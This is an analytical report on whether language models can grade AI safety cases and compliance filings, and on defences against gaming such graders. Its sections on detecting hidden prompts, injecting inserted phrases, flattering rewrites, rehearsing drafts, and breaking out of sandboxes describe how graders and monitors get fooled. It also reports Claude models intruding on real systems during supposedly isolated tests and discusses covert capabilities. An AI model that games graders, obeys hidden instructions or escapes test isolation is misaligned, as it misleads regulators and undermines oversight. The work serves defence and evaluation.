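The three kinds of misalignment are misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that shows up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that shows up only in particular ones. In the report, Anthropic then defends eight numbered claims about the terms. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to easily pursue a hidden aim without leaving traces in their visible reasoning or actions. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims fail if this one does.

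That dependence would be a problem for a grader that scores one section at a time. As an invented example, suppose unknown, widespread misalignment has a 1% probability and safeguards would fail to prevent half of the harm. The expected harm is then 0.5% of what the misalignment would cause without safeguards. If the models do have covert capabilities, the probability might be 5% and the share of harm not prevented 90%, which raises the expected harm ninefold, to 4.5%. A grader could rate the sections on probability and safeguards as convincing but miss that both depend on Claim 1.

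Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Capabilities are improving quickly, so their conclusion will not stay reliable for long. A grader that returned only "low risk: supported" would leave out the reason for the low risk, which matters more than the verdict to anyone deciding about the next model.

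The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring affects the last term of the formula. If, to use invented numbers again, readers of the public version guess that monitoring prevents 90% of the harm and it actually prevents 60%, then 40% of the harm gets through rather than 10%, four times what they expect.

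A grader could not have inferred this from the public text alone. It could have detected marked redactions, but not whether the missing text was reassuring or worrying. It could not sensibly mark down every redaction either, because some protect security or trade secrets.

It could have found other weaknesses, though. In his commentary, Mowshowitz challenges the logic of several claims. For example, much of the evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test and behave accordingly. He also objects that Anthropic examines eight specific routes to catastrophe and then treats them as if they covered all the others. He argues that Anthropic concedes a version of his objection in several places but leaves the report's conclusion unchanged. A good language model could probably make such points too, and they would be useful to a regulator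 even without a score.

None of this suggests that Anthropic tried to game a grader, and one of its decisions is some evidence against it. According to The Next Web, the company wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but rated the risk as low because recent incidents had made it less certain. A grader that accepted the company's arguments might have rated the risk lower than the company did.

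### Right conclusions and inadequate cases

METR reviewed three sections of Anthropic's two 2026 risk reports. Each time, it agreed with the company's risk rating but criticised something else.

| METR's review | Section | Anthropic's rating | METR on the rating | METR's reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | Agreed | Evidence in the report inadequate |
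| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from enough to rule out misalignment confidently |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | Agreed | Models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

Ideally, a grader would have passed all three documents if asked whether their ratings were correct, but failed at least the first if asked whether each document showed that its rating was correct. The second question is the relevant one for a safety case, whose purpose is to justify a conclusion with evidence. Whoever writes the rubric has to specify which question the grader should answer, because a vague request to "assess the report" could produce either verdict.

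In the May review, METR (2026) examined the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A grader could have criticised the small sample from the text, but could not have told the missing answer from a real "no" using the summary alone. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

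Other METR reviews also depended on private material. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, it received a version with five passages that were not in the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. A grader that has only the finished document can't get an explanation for a figure that looks odd.

METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went furthest. The reviewers saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. They agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

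The public can check little of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to disclose that the redactions existed and describe which of its conclusions depended on them. It also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion.

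After such a review, a developer could mislead a grader with one true sentence in its next document, saying that an independent evaluator had agreed with its risk rating but omitting that the evaluator had found the evidence inadequate. A grader could catch the omission only by reading the review itself. This risk is inferred. Brown and colleagues found that graders often abandoned correct verdicts because of an invented expert, and a real one would presumably influence them at least as much.

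#### A gap that the company had missed

Even a grader with all of Anthropic's internal reports would have missed some problems, because the company didn't know about them. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the company's human feedback platforms. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges.

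Anthropic published its February report in the middle of this period. It has since written that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk in February was low rather than very low. The report didn't cover these platforms, so it contained no false sentence about them for a grader to question. A rubric based on the same list of dangers would have omitted them too.

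Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and argues that most such documents can't yet be verified, because AI companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise to confirm or disprove. She adds that no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She would rather see outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own opinions. If she is right, a grader's score for a safety report would look precise but would mostly measure how well the company had argued for a vague claim.

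### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

People assign the best-known public grades for AI developers' safety. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June from model cards, research papers, news reports and other organisations' tests. It also sent the companies 35 questions. Five companies answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

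Seven experts then read sheets of evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The sheets set absolute standards, but each expert decided how to weight each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, averaged the experts' grades for each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (a C+), ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33.

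The institute does not mention using language models to gather evidence or grade in its description of its method. But one link in the report, to an OECD publication, contains a tag that marks visitors sent by ChatGPT, so somebody on the project probably found at least that page with a chatbot.

Human graders face some of the same limits. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it can't verify individual claims, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A false answer to its survey could mislead the experts as easily as it could mislead a model. But the experts could also check the companies' accounts against journalism and a few leaks. The institute's report concludes that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring statements diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. A grader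 given only the companies' documents couldn't make that comparison.

The automated completeness score in *AI Transparency Atlas* was about 80% for both xAI and Anthropic, but the experts gave xAI 0.65, an F. The two assessments took place about half a year apart, and the automated one measured disclosure while the experts judged safety. Still, anyone who used the completeness score in place of the experts' grades would have ranked xAI very differently.

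The gaps between the leading developers are also small enough that presentation could change their ranking. One step on the grading scale, such as from C to C+, is worth about 0.3 points. OpenAI is 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, so Google DeepMind would overtake it if better writing gained it one step in every domain. No experiment has tested whether writing affects these experts' grades that much.

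### When the developer's own model does the reviewing

Anthropic has already used one of its models to review a draft report about its models. According to The Next Web, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The 24-minute review began by stating that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models, and it described the misalignment section as candid and largely faithful.

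It also contained three criticisms. The first was that one part of the report was "more reassuring than the full record supports". The second was that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. The third was that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract description. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but said it had lacked time to address the first two in more detail.

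METR's staff and a Claude model both had private information, and both concluded that redactions had removed something important. Nothing public shows whether they meant the same material. It is encouraging that the model criticised its own developer's document, and a regulator might learn more from giving a model 24 minutes with internal files than from any amount of time with the public text. But this was only one review by the model, and the company commissioned it and chose to publish it. Nobody ran the same exercise on a comparable report by another developer, so we cannot tell whether the model was more lenient with its own developer's report.

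A deeper difficulty is that the report asks whether Claude models are trustworthy, and a review by Claude is only useful to the extent that they are. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is untrustworthy, that a trustworthy model would approve a sound report 90% of the time, and that an untrustworthy one would always approve. Then

chance of an untrustworthy model, given approval = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 5.5%

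With these invented numbers, the model's approval makes the reader slightly more suspicious. Specific criticisms are more useful than praise because people can check them against the records even if they distrust the model. Checking matters because an untrustworthy model could also add some harmless criticisms to look credible.

#### Do models favour their own writing?

A developer's model might also overrate the developer's documents simply because it helped write them and tends to rate its own style highly, a bias researchers call self-preference. It isn't clear how much of these reports models draft, but Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic merges into its production systems, so some staff there very likely use it for prose too.

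The evidence of self-preference described so far, from 2025 and 2026, is suggestive at best. Self-preference may help explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's steadiness in Brown and colleagues' tests and some of the high scores in Chuang and colleagues' and Sarkar's experiments, where models also graded their own writing. But none of these studies separates self-preference from other explanations, such as ordinary leniency.

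A cleaner test would compare graders on documents from several sources:

self-preference = (own grader − other graders, on own documents) − (own grader − other graders, on other documents)

Suppose developer A's model gives A's reports an average of 4.2 and other developers' reports 3.6, while a panel of other graders gives the same two groups 3.9 and 3.5. The model's self-preference is then (4.2 − 3.9) − (3.6 − 3.5) = 0.2 points. The subtraction removes the effects of the real quality of A's reports and the general leniency of A's model, as long as the other graders judge quality fairly. There seems to be no published measurement of this kind for safety reports, so self-preference in this setting is inferred.

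Slanted drafting is somewhat better supported, because the models in *JANUS* slanted the facts in favour of the organisation they wrote for, though nobody has repeated that test with safety reports. A misaligned drafting model might also undermine safety research, which would be worse. Anthropic includes this in its list of routes to catastrophe, and a safety report would be an obvious place to do it.

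#### Models that grade the evidence

Some of these documents already rely on models for their findings, because developers use models to search records that are too large for people to read. To check for misuse of the unfiltered feedback platforms, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That conclusion depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts among 133 million exchanges.

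A similar search has already missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and they found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, the company noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

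Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four doesn't confidently rule out a scan that misses about half of all incidents. If a scan catches each incident independently with probability p, it finds all four with probability p⁴, which is still about 5% when p is 47%. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, which makes them an easy test.

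Outside evaluators use models as well. Cotra mentions that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face has an appendix on methods but doesn't include the prompts. An outsider therefore can't rerun the part of the investigation that used them.

### Few authors, and as much rehearsal as they want

The companies that write these documents are few and rich, and they build the likeliest graders. Rehearsal is therefore easier for them than for any author so far. Suppose a developer writes N drafts of a safety case that make the same factual claims, has a grader read each one m times, and submits the draft with the best average. Part of the winner's lead is luck that won't recur. The part that lasts is, on average,

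lasting gain = k × a² ÷ √(a² + b² ÷ m)

Here a is the typical spread in score from wording, b is the spread from chance between readings of the same draft, and k is how far the best of N drafts usually lies above the average (about 1.54 for ten drafts and 2.51 for a hundred). The table assumes that a and b are each 0.2 points on a five-point scale and that scores follow a bell curve.

| Drafts | Readings of each | Lasting gain (points) |
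|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.48 |

A gain of 0.48 is twice the 0.24 that Chuang and colleagues measured for rewrites of climate disclosures under both limits. If the regulator uses a different grader, the gain is multiplied by the correlation between the two graders' responses to wording, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 0.24. The formula assumes that the developer simply picks the highest-scoring draft, but a developer could also study why some drafts scored better. Marino and colleagues warned that developers could manipulate documentation for graders, but there is no public evidence that any developer has tested drafts of a safety report on a grader in this way.

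If a regulator bought its grader from one of these companies, that would create a further conflict of interest. The vendor could practise on the exact model that would grade its reports, with full access to the model's inner workings. Unless the contract prevented it, the regulator's prompts would also pass through the vendor's servers, so the vendor might see a rubric that was kept secret from everyone else. Using a competitor's model would avoid this, but the grader would then come from a company that gains when its rival fails. These conflicts arise because the companies being graded also sell the leading models. Nobody has shown that such conflicts have changed a score, and a vendor that biased its model on purpose would risk a scandal if anyone found out.

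Few developers write these documents, which also weakens the argument for automated scores in this field. High-risk systems under the AI Act may be so numerous that EUR 7,500 per assessment is a real obstacle, but seven experts graded nine frontier developers, and Mowshowitz worked through a 186-page report for a newsletter. People can read every safety case from a leading developer but not 481 million transcripts, so models are harder to replace for searching the evidence than for grading the document.

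## Technical defences and what they leave open

A regulator that still wants a model to grade documents can make the model harder to fool, but most available defences work against only one or two of the four routes to a higher score. The table gives a rough judgement of each defence, based on the evidence that follows.

| Defence | Hidden instructions | Inserted phrases | Flattering rewriting | False facts |
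|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare visible and extracted text | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Separate instructions from the document | Partly | No | No | No |
| Rewrite the document neutrally | Unclear | No | Perhaps | No |
| Check claims against evidence | No | With good evidence | Little | With good evidence |
| Train on manipulated text | Partly | Perhaps | Little | No |
| Use several graders | Partly | Partly | Partly | Hardly |

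### Comparing the page with the extracted text

Murray's *PhantomLint* finds hidden instructions by comparing what a page shows with what software extracts from the file. It searches the file block by block for passages that resemble any of a short list of typical prompts. For each match, it makes an image of that part of the page, runs text recognition on it, and lists any words that are in the file but not in the image. The method of hiding hardly matters, because white type, tiny type and text placed off the page are all missing from the image.

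The software found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, and raised 3 false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML. It took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs in which roughly 1% contained hidden instructions. If the same share of 10,000 compliance filings contained them and the software performed as well, it would raise about 100 correct alarms and 9 false ones.

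The perfect detection rate is limited evidence of how well the software works, because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching Google for typical phrases, and the software looks for similar ones. All three of its alarms on accepted ICML papers were false, although the conference's organisers had reported hidden prompts in some of them. Either the authors had removed the prompts from the public copies or the software missed them.

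*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) reports a larger test on 29,322 computer-generated PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a filter from Meta that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the hidden instructions in the test set. A detector that also used the file's structure, such as font sizes and text positions, caught 971 of 973.

That detector also raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless files. Judging by the published figures, nearly all of these came from the half that the researchers had made to match the tampered files, so the false alarm rate was about 8% on lookalikes and close to zero on ordinary files. The rate on real filings would depend on how many honest ones resemble tampered ones. Scanned documents, for example, often contain an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable.

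All the files were one page long, and nobody tried to evade the detector. It also did badly on some hiding methods it had not trained on. When instructions were spread through the text as acrostics, it ranked the tampered file above its harmless twin in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

A model may notice hidden text without special software and still act on it. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) reports a small experiment from November 2026 that asked two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, for worked answers to an algebra quiz. The page showed five problems and an optional challenge, but the file also contained a hidden sixth problem. Both assistants pointed out that the sixth problem was not on the printed page, and both solved it anyway. Codex also wrote that it was treating embedded notes as content, not as instructions.

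The assistants did ignore other hidden requests, including one to identify themselves. Howard ran each assistant only once on each version of the quiz, so we can't estimate a failure rate from the experiment. But it shows that a model can detect hidden text, ignore the obvious commands in it and still be influenced by the rest. A grader could similarly ignore a hidden order to give full marks but count a hidden paragraph about staff training as evidence.

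*PhantomLint* could miss that paragraph too, because it checks only passages that look like prompts. It is safer to give the grader only the text that recognition software reads from the page image. This causes some errors, and two of the three false alarms at ICML came from letters outside the English alphabet. Recognition software can also read near-white text that people can't see, so Murray had to blur low-contrast areas first. Even a perfect comparison would not protect against text that people can see.

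### Keeping instructions apart from the document

A second defence lets the suspicious text reach the model but tries to stop the model from obeying it. The simplest version puts markers around the document and tells the model in the prompt that everything between them is material to judge. Barach's software does this for CVs and first deletes any copies of the markers from the CV, so that an applicant can't end the marked section early.

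In Barach's tests on 104 CVs, every injected CV changed the outcome when there was no defence. Filters alone left 16.7% of the attacks working, and the markers alone stopped all of them. However, the "model" in these tests was a simple program that Barach wrote to obey only instructions outside the markers, so the markers could not fail. David C pointed out that real models don't enforce this boundary. When Tomazini and colleagues gave their chatbots the warning, 40% of the relevant attacks still worked.

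Training can make a model more likely to ignore instructions in text marked as untrusted. *SecOPD* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which developers reserve a special type of message for untrusted text, insert simulated injections into it, and train the model to answer as it would have without them. Attackers who adapt their text to a particular defence still often succeed, even against thoroughly tested systems, according to *Heads of Security* (2026). *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way. The proof doesn't rule out a very low failure rate, which may be enough for a regulator that has other checks.

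Strong separation can also harm honest companies. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) inserted a question into a document and gave models a task such as translating the whole text. A model could translate the question with the rest, mistakenly answer it, or leave it out. Security is the share of cases in which the model didn't answer the question, and fidelity is the share in which it either translated or answered it.

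| Model | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained to separate | 99.3% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.4% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 61.6% | 89.9% |

None of the 48 set-ups did well on both security and fidelity. Longer reasoning helped somewhat, since the highest setting raised security by 12.6 points on average and lowered fidelity by only 0.9.

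The tasks didn't include grading, but technical documentation is full of sentences that look like instructions, such as "stop the system if the sensor fails". A grader that skips them could miss the evidence that a company has a stop procedure. Suppose every filing contains one such sentence, 1% of filings also contain an attack, and the rates for Llama apply to grading. Over 1,000 filings, the training would prevent about 5 hijacked verdicts and cause the grader to skip a legitimate sentence in 255 more filings. The training would be worthwhile only if a hijacked verdict did about 50 times as much harm as a skipped sentence. That may well be true for a safety case, but probably not for a routine filing.

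### Rewriting the document before grading

If flattering style raises scores, a regulator could have a model rewrite every document in the same plain style and grade only the rewritten version. To measure whether it works against flattery, a researcher would need an original and a flattering version of the same document:

remaining gain = score of (flattering version, rewritten neutrally) − score of (original, rewritten neutrally)

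The defence works if this is close to zero. There seems to be no published measurement of this kind for compliance documents.

The nearest evidence on neutral rewriting comes from mathematics. *RealMath-Eval* took 72 student answers that a grader had misjudged by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format without changing the reasoning. The grader still misjudged 88.9% of them by at least two points and gave the correct mark to only 2.8%. The result shows that many large grading errors have nothing to do with style, so rewriting can't fix them. It doesn't show that rewriting fails against flattery, because the students weren't trying to impress anyone.

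The rewriting can also introduce errors. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) told models to reword scientific claims without changing their meaning, and found that this changed a checking model's ratings of how strongly the evidence supported them. Some of the rewording only corrected grammar. The model that rewrote climate disclosures for Chuang and colleagues also introduced errors. A neutral prompt should reduce such errors, but a company that failed because the regulator's software had dropped a detail would have good grounds to complain.

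A less intrusive option is to leave the text alone and warn the grader about its style. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) describes a system for research proposals in which a separate model identifies the style, estimates how far it is from neutral, and passes both to the grader with an instruction on how to correct for the style. The grader still reads the original wording, so no details are lost.

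Neither method helps much against inserted phrases or false facts. A good neutral rewrite of "Client can absorb a total loss" would still contain that claim.

### Checking claims against evidence

Of the six defences, only claim checking directly tests whether a document's claims are true. Software splits the document into separate claims, looks for evidence on them, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. For example, the sentence "Trained staff review every high-risk decision, as an independent expert has confirmed" contains at least four claims: that staff review every such decision, that the staff are trained, that an expert confirmed this, and that the expert is independent. The decision log, the training records and the expert's report could support or contradict these claims. A rubric that gives no credit for unsupported claims would remove most of the benefit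 of inserted phrases.

A company that lies in its documentation may also forge the evidence used to check it, such as a training record. The checker can also make mistakes. If it judges each claim correctly 98% of the time, it will produce four wrong findings on average in a document with 200 claims. It would also do little against a document in which every statement is true but the emphasis is misleading.

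*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, seems at first to count against this defence. It compared graders that applied a whole rubric at once with graders that scored each sub-criterion separately, with software combining the scores into a weighted total. The tasks included marking 235 school essays and judging how far chatbots had complied with harmful requests. The table shows the average difference between the graders' scores and human experts' scores, as a share of the scale.

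| Model | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, split rubric | Harmful requests, whole rubric | Harmful requests, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 9.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8% | 14.2% | 11.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9% | 15.5% | 10.5% | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 38.7% |

Splitting the rubric increased the error in all ten comparisons, though only negligibly for GPT-4.1 on essays. But Dev and colleagues split the rubric, whereas claim checking splits the document and uses outside evidence. Their graders had only the text, and nobody was trying to mislead them. Unlike the persuasiveness of an essay, the existence of a training record doesn't depend on the rest of the file.

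They also tested something closer to claim checking, in which the model answered yes or no for one required item at a time. On biology questions with long lists of required items, this reduced the error for the three smaller models (from 26.3% to 15.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku) but slightly increased it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. On a second biology task, it increased the error for all five models. Most of these differences could be due to chance.

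A sensible compromise would be to check the claims one by one, then give a single grader the whole document, the whole rubric and the results of the checks. The RAND results support applying the rubric all at once, but they don't test this combination, and the study used models that are now old.

### Training graders on manipulated text

Developers can also show a grader manipulated texts during training and penalise it for scoring them too highly. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (February 2026), Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin tested this on three kinds of small model that score text, two used for search and one for rating chatbot answers. For most kinds of manipulation, they made an altered copy of each training text and penalised the model whenever the copy scored higher than the original.

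The table shows how often three kinds of manipulation succeeded against a model that ranks search results. Inserting an unrelated sentence counted as a success if it raised a relevant passage's score at all. The other two counted as successes only if they moved an irrelevant passage to the top of the ranking.

| Training | Unrelated sentence inserted | Search query inserted | Small typing changes |
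|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 3.1% | 94.2% |
| On typing changes | 23.0% | 3.1% | 75.6% |
| On inserted text | 0.2% | 0.03% | 96.2% |
| On paraphrases | 21.1% | 2.6% | 95.9% |
| Several methods combined | 0.3% | 0.03% | 80.8% |

Training on inserted text almost eliminated successful attacks of that kind but did nothing against typing changes, and training on typing changes did nothing against inserted text. Combining the methods gave the best overall protection without making the model worse at its normal task. The rates in the last column are high partly because the simulated attacker could make up to 512 rounds of edits. The combined training more than doubled the average number of rounds an attacker needed, from 122 to 273.

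The search-query column is encouraging for regulators, because inserting a query's words resembles inserting a rubric's words. The paraphrase row is less encouraging. Tamber and colleagues trained the model to give similar scores to differently worded versions of the same text, but this added little protection against any of the attacks. Such training seems suited to countering flattering rewrites, but they didn't test those.

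It is also harder to say which inserted text is unwanted in compliance than in search. Adding a random sentence to a passage never makes it more relevant to a search, so any rise in the passage's score is an error. But a new sentence about monthly log reviews may deserve credit in a compliance document, although a grader could be trained to give it none without evidence. The regulator would also need a model that it or its supplier can retrain, and would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models or document writers found a new trick.

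### Using several graders

A panel of graders seems an obvious safeguard, because an author has to fool most of them. How much it helps depends on whether the graders fail on the same documents. Suppose a manipulated document has a 30% chance of fooling each of three graders. If their errors are independent, then

chance of fooling a majority = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

chance of fooling all three = 0.3³ = 2.7%

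If the graders always fail together, both chances are 30% and the panel is no better than one grader.

For ordinary grading errors, the evidence is strongly against independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two chatbot answers. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. The researchers convert such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent graders:

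effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

In the 30% example, the three graders would have a correlation of 0.56 if they shared one outcome 56% of the time and were independent otherwise.

| Graders' errors | Majority fooled | All three fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Correlation of 0.56 | 26.3% | 18.0% |
| Always together | 30% | 30% |

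A majority vote then barely improves on a single grader. Requiring all three graders to pass a document helps more, but it also rejects more honest companies. If each grader wrongly fails a good document 10% of the time, then under the same assumptions at least one of the three will fail it 17.5% of the time. It is probably better to send documents on which the graders disagree to a person than to fail them automatically.

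Larger panels don't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Simulated graders with the same error rates but independent errors reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that taking the median score of several graders did not clearly beat the best single grader on any of its seven test sets.

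Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors less similar but doesn't always improve the verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of graders rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the chatbot answers, slightly worse than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

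These studies used unmanipulated texts, and manipulation may affect models more unevenly than ordinary difficulty does. Sarkar's two graders agreed moderately on clean Consumer Duty promotions (kappa = 0.49) but barely more than chance on the manipulated ones (0.16). Many of the laboratory tricks worked on one model but failed on others. A panel might therefore work better against a careless manipulator than the correlation of 0.56 suggests.

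A careful manipulator could undo that advantage by testing drafts on the same models, though one who states a false fact does not need to. Even if the graders' errors are independent and each draft has only a 2.7% chance of fooling all three, someone who tests 25 drafts has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that does.

### Testing a grader before relying on it

A regulator can measure how well any of these defences works by testing it on manipulated documents. It could take documents that experts have already scored, make versions that use each of the four routes, and run the grader several times on every version. The test should cover the whole system, since Sarkar's cascade passed every manipulated "fair, clear and not misleading" promotion at its keyword stage, before any of them reached the language model. It should also include the rule-deletion test, which shows whether the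 grader's verdicts depend on the rubric.

The results should include a deception rate for each requirement and each route, as Sarkar recommends for each principle, alongside the pass rate for the same documents before anyone changed them. If a grader makes no errors on n manipulated documents, its true deception rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 10% for 30 documents and 1% for 300. According to *SecOPD*, fixed test attacks make a model look safer than it is, so the test should also include attacks by people trying to beat the specific grader.

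Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published a statistical method that can separate real differences between documents from a grader's general leniency and its response to manipulation. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fit a regression in which each score depends on who graded the text and on features of the text, such as its length or which model wrote it. For gaming, the relevant feature would be whether the text is the original or the manipulated version:

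underlying score = baseline + grader effect + version effect + extra effect of this version on this grader

This invented example shows how the parts separate.

| | Original | Manipulated | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Grader's average | 3.4 | 4.1 | 0.7 |

The grader scores the originals 0.4 points higher than the experts do, which is general leniency. The experts think the new versions are 0.2 points better. The remaining 0.5 points are the extra effect on the grader and the best estimate of gaming. Subtracting 0.4 from every score would correct the leniency but would not remove these 0.5 points.

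Simple subtraction gives the same answer here, but the regression doesn't treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9. It can also allow for differences between individual experts and documents, and it produces a range of plausible values for each effect. Dubois and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what size of difference is too small to matter. Their examples use simulated scores, so they show how the method works but provide no evidence about real graders.

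The method measures the grader's bias relative to the experts, so it can miss bias caused by false facts. If the experts believe an invented claim, their scores rise along with the grader's, and the regression treats the lie as a real improvement. To test false facts, researchers therefore need companies whose true conduct they already know, either because they invented the companies or because somebody has inspected them.

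## Audit rules that make gaming harder or costlier

Audit rules can change what a company gains by trying to fool a grader, while technical defences only make the grader harder to fool. The rules determine what earns a good score, how many attempts a company gets, what it loses if caught, and how much the auditor sees besides the document.

### A pass mark that allows for gaming

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, imagine a school that uses this fact to select pupils. Once parents find out, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The paper models the problem as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change what the Jury will measure. The Contestant maximises

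payoff = verdict − cost of the change

where the verdict is +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, and a Contestant who would fail makes the change only if it costs less than 2. The Jury wants its verdict to be right about the Contestant as they were before the change.

A Jury that expects gaming can raise its pass mark. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents will buy up to 50 more to get a place. A pass mark of 150 then admits the right children, but a family with 100 books now has to buy 50 useless ones to get its child a place.

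Raising the cost of gaming works only if gaming gets expensive before everyone can pass. In the toy model of compliance documents, where a paragraph costs EUR 500 and always convinces the grader, a company with no real practices can score ten out of ten for EUR 5,000, so no pass mark would separate it from a good company.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to design near-optimal rules when costs behave like the price of books, but proved that the problem is computationally hard for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even a locally optimal rule is hard to find. Both hardness results concern worst cases, and a regulator that only has to choose one pass mark can try several values.

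### When a score rewards improvement

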